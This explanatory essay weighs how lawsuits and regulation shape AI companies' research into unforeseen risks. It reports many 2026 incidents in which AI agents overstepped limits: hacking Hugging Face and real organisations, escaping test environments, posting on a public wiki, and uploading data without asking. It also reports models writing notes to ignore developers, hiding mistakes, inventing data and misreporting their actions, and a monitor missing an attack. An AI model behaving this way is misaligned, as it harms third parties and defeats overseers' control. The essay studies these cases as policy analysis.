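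In October at least eight states were suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that harms ranging from encouraging suicide to hacking by AI agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

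The same week, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices. OpenAI said it would engage constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

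California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. California calls the attack entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses.

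#### Research as a liability

California's lawyers based much of their case on OpenAI's own statements. They cite its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. They also cite its admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. A company that had never issued a warning, made a promise or counted its incidents would have given them less evidence. Under consumer law, a company that promises careful testing and falls short may have deceived its customers, a risk it can avoid by promising nothing.

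The danger is greatest for broad searches, because their early findings are mostly guesses. In the earlier example of a search that turned up 1,000 odd patterns, a good reviewer raised 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Each alarm would leave a written record. If an injury years later happened to resemble one of the false alarms, a jury might take that alarm for a warning the company had ignored. A rival that had never searched would have no such record.

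Lawyers can also make research worse without stopping it. They may tell researchers to narrow the question, avoid plain language or send drafts to the legal department first. A researcher who has to justify every odd observation to a lawyer will probably write fewer of them down.

#### Ignorance as a liability

California also blames OpenAI for what it failed to notice. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Keeping fewer records would not have hidden the attack, because the victim discovered it. The states that sued in October similarly accuse OpenAI of inadequate testing.

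People harmed by a chatbot may also have better evidence than people harmed by a chemical, because the conversation is in writing and both the user and the company may have a copy. A transcript shows what the chatbot told the person and when, though it does not prove that the chatbot caused the harm. In the chemical example, better evidence would raise the victims' chance of proving their case from 5 per cent towards the 40 per cent at which the company stops profiting from not knowing. A company that finds a fault early may also be able to fix it before anyone has a reason to sue.

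On this view, Meta's settlement is a warning against hiding research. A company that publishes a bad result and acts on it can still be sued for negligence, but it is much harder to accuse it of deceiving the public. California also wants more disclosure, and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

#### Which effect is likely to be stronger

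Whether the law rewards ignorance probably depends on whether the danger is already recognized. A lawyer can ask why OpenAI did not watch its test environment more closely, because monitoring is a familiar precaution. Before February 2025, no lawyer would have thought to ask why a company had not trained a model on insecure code and then questioned it about marriage. The lawsuits make ignorance of recognized dangers expensive, but a company that never looked for unanticipated ones still has little to fear from a negligence claim, while one that wrote down a half-formed suspicion has given its opponents something to use against it.

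The suits are therefore likely to increase directed testing, and may discourage broad inquiry unless courts apply strict liability or protect companies that investigate and report in good faith. This prediction is based on incentives. The states had not proved their claims by early December 2026, and a company's research budget could change for other reasons. Better evidence would come from comparing the studies that companies started, stopped or moved under legal supervision before and after the suits.

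Lawsuits can also reveal risks, because once a victim has described a new kind of harm in court, developers know to test for it. But by then someone has been hurt, and a confidential settlement may keep the details from other companies.

Companies can also do the research under their lawyers' supervision and try to keep it confidential. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any findings. The federal judge who approved the 2026 settlement also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Confidential research may help a company fix its own product, but outsiders cannot build on it as Rowland and Molina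 built on Lovelock's measurements.

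## What AI companies study and what they have found

A company can keep its research confidential, so outsiders have to judge what it studies mainly from its papers, policies and public reports. Three groups measured parts of this record in 2024 and 2025 and found that companies had published very little on some kinds of danger. In 2026 companies disclosed several serious faults in their own models, including some that outsiders had no reason to expect from published papers or policies.

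### Eighty safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a public archive for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They then assigned each of the 80 papers to the category that suited it best.

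| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 | 39 per cent |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24 per cent |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13 per cent |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11 per cent |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4 per cent |
| Honesty | 3 | 4 per cent |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | 3 per cent |
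| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3 per cent |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave | 1 | 1 per cent |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 per cent |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0 per cent |

The count covers technical work on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. It leaves out research on reducing the risks of models already in use, so a study of how ChatGPT affects lonely people would not have qualified. Every category is also a topic somebody had already named. The table therefore shows which known problems the companies wrote about, but gives little indication of how much open-ended research they did.

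With only 80 papers, one omission can change the results. DeepMind helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed the paper "Melting Pot 2.0" because its title contained none of the search terms. Including it would have made papers on interactions between AI systems as numerous as papers on models built to misbehave.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of research, in reputation, in dealing with regulators and in the usefulness of their products. They identified three neglected subjects that they did not expect to become much more attractive to companies. Safety by design is slow and speculative. Interactions between AI systems are neglected because if several companies' systems cause an accident together, nobody knows whom to blame. Building models to misbehave could alarm the public, invite regulation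 and help prove in court that the company knew its products might be unsafe. This legal risk is the same one Wagner described for chemical makers.

### Two years after the forecast

The forecast about models built to misbehave looks too pessimistic. Anthropic has since published its game of finding a model's hidden objective, its study of a model that learned to cheat on coding exercises, and its audit of three models that acted as saboteurs. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for Anthropic as an exception, because its researchers pioneered the method and might continue with it against the company's commercial interest. OpenAI is a better test of the forecast, and in 2025 it trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields to find out why such training made the model malicious. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) lists that work and a study of scheming among the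 findings the company had tried to share with the public.

A few prominent papers show that fear of bad publicity and lawsuits did not stop two of the three companies from publishing on the subject. Showing that the subject's share has risen above 1 per cent would take a new count by the same method.

The forecast about interactions between AI systems is harder to judge, because most of the new evidence comes from accidents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI later reported that models in separate training runs had exchanged messages. All of these systems were OpenAI's, so it was clear whom to blame. The obstacle that Delaney and colleagues described still applies to accidents involving agents from different companies.

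They expected companies to do more work on controlling models that may be misaligned if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. This forecast has been more accurate. By September 2026, Anthropic was testing several systems for monitoring its models and blocking dangerous actions, and had reported which of its past incidents each system would have caught.

### Research on effects on users

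Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Separately, they searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with high-risk subjects. They credited a company with half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

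On this measure, 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural effects such as persuasion and flattery. None of these papers covered addiction to AI or relationships with it.

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to commercial incentives. But the universities had published more than twice as many papers in total, and the two figures are almost the same as a share of each group's output.

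| Subject | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | University papers | Share of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural effects | 6 | 0.4 per cent | 16 | 0.4 per cent |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6 per cent | 28 | 0.8 per cent |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5 per cent | 53 | 1.5 per cent |
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6 per cent | 53 | 1.5 per cent |

Universities have studied behavioural effects little, and one likely reason is that companies seldom share their records of how people use their models. Protecting a product cannot be the reason, because universities do not sell chatbots. If lack of access to records is the reason, commercial secrecy could still be holding the research back, and opening the records would help more than changing what companies choose to study.

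The other rows fit the economic argument better. Companies gave twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and customers notice wrong answers. Companies gave a much smaller share to misinformation than universities did, and misinformation often hurts people who are not customers. This evidence is only suggestive, because universities also have medical schools and political scientists, which would produce a similar pattern even without a profit motive.

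The number 6 is itself uncertain. The search terms for behavioural effects included "reward-hacking", which has little to do with users, but not "loneliness" or "emotional reliance". The experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks came out in the last month of the period, and the search would have missed it unless its title or abstract used one of the listed words.

The paper does not support the claim in the same team's summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that 96 per cent of corporate safety research stops before a product reaches the market. The paper's 4 per cent figure refers to 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, and most of the remaining 96 per cent are not about safety. When Strauss and colleagues had AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, between 15 and 35 per cent dealt substantively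 with systems in use. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16 per cent against 12.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Companies' written policies bear more directly on unanticipated risk, because a policy can commit a company to look for dangers it has not already listed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

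Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on finding new kinds of risk. A score of 10 per cent means that the company's framework barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for discovering a kind of risk it had not already named.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score does not mean a company is unusually careless. But scores on this criterion were low even compared with the low scores on other criteria. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but there was hardly any practice to copy on new kinds of risk.

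The scores measure what companies promise, and practice can be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. xAI, by contrast, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company that searches for unknown dangers has a reason to leave that search out of its framework.

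The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, and Anthropic has issued several newer versions since. The Future of Life Institute's criticisms of the 2026 frameworks do not show whether any company now commits to looking for new kinds of risk.

### How the faults of 2026 came to light

The companies' own disclosures are better evidence of what they do in practice. The disclosures also allow a rough test of the claim that broad inquiry finds faults that directed testing misses, because in most cases it is known who noticed the fault and what they were doing at the time.

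| Fault | Who or what found it | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Accident during directed testing |
| Unwanted behaviour by an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods | Monitoring of use inside the company | Monitoring |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | Anthropic's review of old test records, after OpenAI's disclosure | Accident during directed testing, found by a directed search |
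| A fourth break-in by Claude | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | The same, partly by luck |
| OpenAI's agents write thousands of posts on a public wiki | Outside researchers | Outside investigation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions | OpenAI's evaluations | Directed testing |
| Assorted faults in ChatGPT conversations | AI models that looked for conversations in which users grew unhappy | Broad inquiry |

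Only the last row is clearly an example of broad inquiry by a company. This is weak evidence about how well broad inquiry works, because a method that companies seldom use will produce few findings even if it works well.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to one of three organisations.

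The tests measured hacking skill by having Claude try to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

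Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest attack dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months before OpenAI's announcement prompted anyone to look. A company that discloses an incident does not itself benefit when others then check their own records. OpenAI bore the embarrassment of going first, while Anthropic, its partner and the affected organisations learned something they could use.

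The first review missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A filter selected 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Although it covered many kinds of records, the filter looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that misbehaved in some strange way without using the internet.

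#### A second explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation, and the company took this to be what Claude really believed. By September Anthropic had changed its view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

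Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task. It had seen milder forms of both before. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic had therefore anticipated the traits but not the situation that brought them out, as it had never run a hacking test that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and was impossible to solve within the test's bounds.

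Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. In every case the newer models first stated that they were in a simulation, which was correct this time, so the 30 per cent may not carry over to the real world. The episode shows how an accident can become a directed test for later models. It also showed that one of Anthropic's newer monitoring methods would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

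#### Did disclosure cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic had self-interested reasons to publish the July report. It had to warn the organisations its models had attacked, and any of them could have disclosed the attacks. The report also compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, whose models had exploited a previously unknown weakness to escape, and noted that the newest Claude model had stopped by itself. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement was partly marketing, and quoted an analyst who mockingly paraphrased it as a boast that Anthropic had hacked three companies to OpenAI's one.

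That reading fits the September report less well, because the report withdrew the more flattering explanation given in July. A company that cared only about its image could have let that explanation stand. But Anthropic had by then agreed to let METR investigate, and may have preferred to correct the account before someone else did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, where it had deliberately given the model internet access.

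### OpenAI's wiki and its six reports

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models. If OpenAI already understood what its agents had done, this was a concealed risk in the sense used here.

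The rules appeared on 16 September with six examples, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
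- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through OpenAI's internal software store.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites so that others could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Fried and Sabin do not explain how staff first noticed each of these, so it is unclear how many were found by testing. Several look like familiar faults in a new setting. Researchers had worried for years about models that hide mistakes, but they would be unlikely to look for a conversation in a software store.

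Some of the behaviour may also have been harmless. *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no change in behaviour after one model's notes urged it to be free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI's rules favour publishing cases even when their significance is uncertain, which is unusual for a company facing lawsuits.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior managers. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that involve other organisations can take longer. The oldest behaviour among the six examples dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it.

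OpenAI presented the reports as voluntary, and no law specified their contents. But they came eight weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure and twelve days after outsiders exposed the wiki posts. Under that pressure, a company may gain more by publishing its faults than by waiting for others to find them. Whether OpenAI continues the reports in a year without such pressure will be better evidence of its motives. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than the company expected and that its controls had fallen short. Many security experts thought basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. If so, the incidents support better directed work more than broad inquiry.

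### Looking for conversations that went wrong

OpenAI has also searched for faults in ChatGPT without a list of what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, even if they do not know what went wrong. AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, and picked out those in which the user's mood had worsened. They then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause the change, and grouped the results into themes.

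Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's specification for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented reports of its progress while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows without a backup. One model ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. Each reply was acceptable on its own, so a test that scored replies one at a time would have passed them all.

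Most of the published examples break a rule that OpenAI had already written. Although the search was open-ended, it mainly found new instances of known kinds of fault. These instances are still useful, because a tester would not know from a general rule such as "be honest" to check whether a model falsely claims to be working in the background.

Because the method starts with unhappy users, it tends to miss important harms that people enjoy, such as flattery. It also cannot show what happens after the conversation ends.

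The project is a weak counterexample to the claim that companies never fund broad inquiry, because companies have the most commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers. A search for effects on people who never use ChatGPT would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to look for problems.

In July 2026, after its long-running model behaved in ways that its evaluations had not caught, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". That is the general argument for broad inquiry, but OpenAI's remedy was close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause. Critics of the argument usually favour these measures over broad inquiry.

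### A model that OpenAI did not release

Directed testing had its clearest success in September. OpenAI had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the limits of its task and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

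OpenAI gave up a release because of what its tests found, which counts against the view that companies ignore bad results when a release is due. When it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it had no test for flattery, only its testers' unease about the model. This time it had two tests and a previous model to compare against. A company can act on a number much more easily than on a suspicion. The shelved release therefore shows how OpenAI responded to a fault it had tests for, but it doesn't show that the company would have stopped for one that nobody had described.

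OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it went only weeks without a new flagship. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision, which followed other recent pauses in its development of new models. But Jackson objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If the managers had interpreted the results differently, the same tests would have protected nobody.

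### Unpublished work and departing staff

The public record would be misleading if companies were withholding their least welcome findings. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a press report that DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. DeepMind had also taken on more work on Google's Gemini products, so its researchers may instead have had fewer papers to write. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research is better kept private because a paper on how to block an attack can help attackers.

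In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

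If the allegation is right, OpenAI was narrowing what it published on a subject where bad news could hurt the whole industry. Kwon's reply does not really contradict it, since a company can both build solutions and publish the problems. But the allegation is based on a few people's accounts, and unpublished drafts are not available to compare with the published papers.

Employees who resigned in 2026 had a different complaint. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and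 called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

These criticisms are mostly about how fast the companies are moving. They do not show that managers blocked a particular line of research, although someone who writes safety reports is well placed to know what they leave out.

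Research can also continue elsewhere after a researcher leaves. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, went to Anthropic to continue similar work. He could do so because a rival company wanted the research. Work that no company considers worth funding may end when the people doing it leave.

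### Founders and employees who care about safety

Profit does not fully explain what AI companies choose to study. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three companies in their study were motivated partly by a wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The researchers left values out of their forecast because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research, and because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the stakes rose.

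Delaney and colleagues' count of papers suggests that a company's values affect what it researches. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, roughly two thirds of the total, although it was much smaller than Google DeepMind. The three companies in the count sold similar products and faced similar rules, so commercial incentives should have pushed them towards similar research. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain the difference. They could also find little commercial reason for any company to do Anthropic's early work on deliberately deceptive models, which supports the same explanation.

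Founders who care about safety may care about some dangers more than others. Strauss and colleagues argue that a long-standing concern with human extinction has drawn company research, and later some university research, towards what models might do on their own and away from everyday harms such as bias and addiction. If they are right, concern about safety can narrow a company's research, much as the profit motive can. This would help explain why companies that spend heavily on safety still publish so little about loneliness.

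This argument has limits, because a strong interest in one danger can lead researchers to faults that matter for others, provided they are free to follow up what they notice. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk discovered emergent misalignment, which also applies to ordinary products. Strauss and colleagues count reward hacking among the neglected behavioural subjects, but it is also a central interest of researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

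Employees' values matter most when a rule depends on someone choosing to speak up. OpenAI's reporting system relies on staff to flag odd behaviour and to persist if managers overrule them. A researcher who has just watched colleagues resign over safety may be more inclined to speak up, or may also decide to leave. If the employees who care most leave, the company could receive fewer reports even if its written procedure stays the same.

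## Rules, outside access and public money

A company's search for risks may not last if it depends on goodwill, because employees who care about safety can leave and the company's priorities can change. Laws, outside researchers and public money could make the search more dependable. How much each helps with unanticipated risks depends on whether it requires or pays for a search beyond known dangers, and on whether it punishes whoever finds one.

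### Medicines

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to give the government evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it, so they have to do safety research to enter the market. Their rivals have to do it too, so a careful company does not fall behind a careless one. This rule requires testing as well as disclosure, whereas a rule that requires only disclosure can discourage testing.

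West Germany had no such law when Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, often for morning sickness, and it caused severely shortened limbs or other defects in about 10,000 children. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked the defects to the drug, and the company withdrew it in Germany that November.

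Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had meanwhile kept thalidomide off the American market. She thought the evidence was thin, and then read a report that the drug damaged adults' nerves. She also asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, which the maker could not supply. Her insistence on settling the question of nerve damage kept out a drug that also caused limb defects, a far worse harm that nobody had yet described.

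Until 1962, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object by a deadline. That year Congress required the FDA's explicit approval, controlled trials to show that a drug worked, and reports of side effects after release. Britain started its own reporting scheme in 1964.

Drug trials are more open-ended than most AI evaluations. A trial tests a specific benefit, but the investigators also record every medical problem the participants develop, whether or not they suspect the drug, and a comparison group shows which problems the drug made more common. Trials are limited mainly by their size and length. For long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, an international guideline asks for about 1,500 people in all, including 100 who have taken the drug for a year. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 1,500 develops could still affect 1 user in 500, and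 one that takes a year to appear could affect 3 in 100 even if none of the 100 long-term participants develops it.

After a drug is released, American drug makers have 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected, where "unexpected" means that the drug's label does not list it. The most urgent reporting duty therefore applies to unlisted harms. Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, although a patient's lawyer may still use the report.

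This system works best for striking injuries. Doctors noticed a cluster of the limb defects caused by thalidomide because such defects were so rare. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the painkiller Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, but Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon showed that taking it for more than 18 months raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

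Slower harms can go unnoticed for decades. Doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol from the 1940s, but researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. Doctors also fail to report most of the side effects they see. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

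### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. When the code opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

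The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks "that could stem from the model and be systemic", drawn from five broad types that include risks to public health and to society as a whole. The examples given include risks to public mental health and concentration of power.

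The code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is a much clearer requirement for broad inquiry than anything in the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. The code also suggests interviewing lay people and studying effects on vulnerable groups, though companies can choose other methods.

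The requirement has gaps. Open-ended testing is part of analysing a risk the company has already identified, so a company could look for odd behaviour connected with cyberattacks and nowhere else. A systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which might exclude a harm to lonely users that older models cause too. And a company can skip outside evaluation of a model that resembles an earlier safe one if the company meets certain conditions. One is that the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to arise, and a danger it has not anticipated would never breach that condition.

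The code treats people who find faults fairly well. It states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. But this promise covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access, not others who find faults.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

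There is little evidence so far that the rules have had an effect. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

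These questions concerned incidents that were already public. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Uuk also reports an open letter warning that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs more capacity to check them. OpenAI had published an account of how its practices match the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The code therefore affects what companies write down, but nobody has shown that it has made any company search more widely for risks.

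### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits most of its requirements to catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control. The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could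 have anticipated, and "single incident" excludes slow harm spread over millions of users. The framework the law requires must cover ten subjects, which do not include finding new kinds of danger.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as drug makers do under the American drug rule. But drug makers must report side effects that the label does not list, while AI companies must report only events that fit one of four definitions written in advance. Three of the definitions require injury or other serious harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour and applies only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. In August a state emergency official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who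 chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Under SB 53, a company does not break the law by making an inaccurate statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Employees of large companies can report concerns anonymously within the company, and developers may not retaliate. But these employee protections cover only catastrophic risks and breaches of the act. A researcher who found that a chatbot was slowly making people lonelier would have to rely on other laws.

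Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's summaries start only in 2027. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for the company, but it keeps rivals from learning about a fault and checking their own models for it, as Anthropic did after OpenAI publicly disclosed one.

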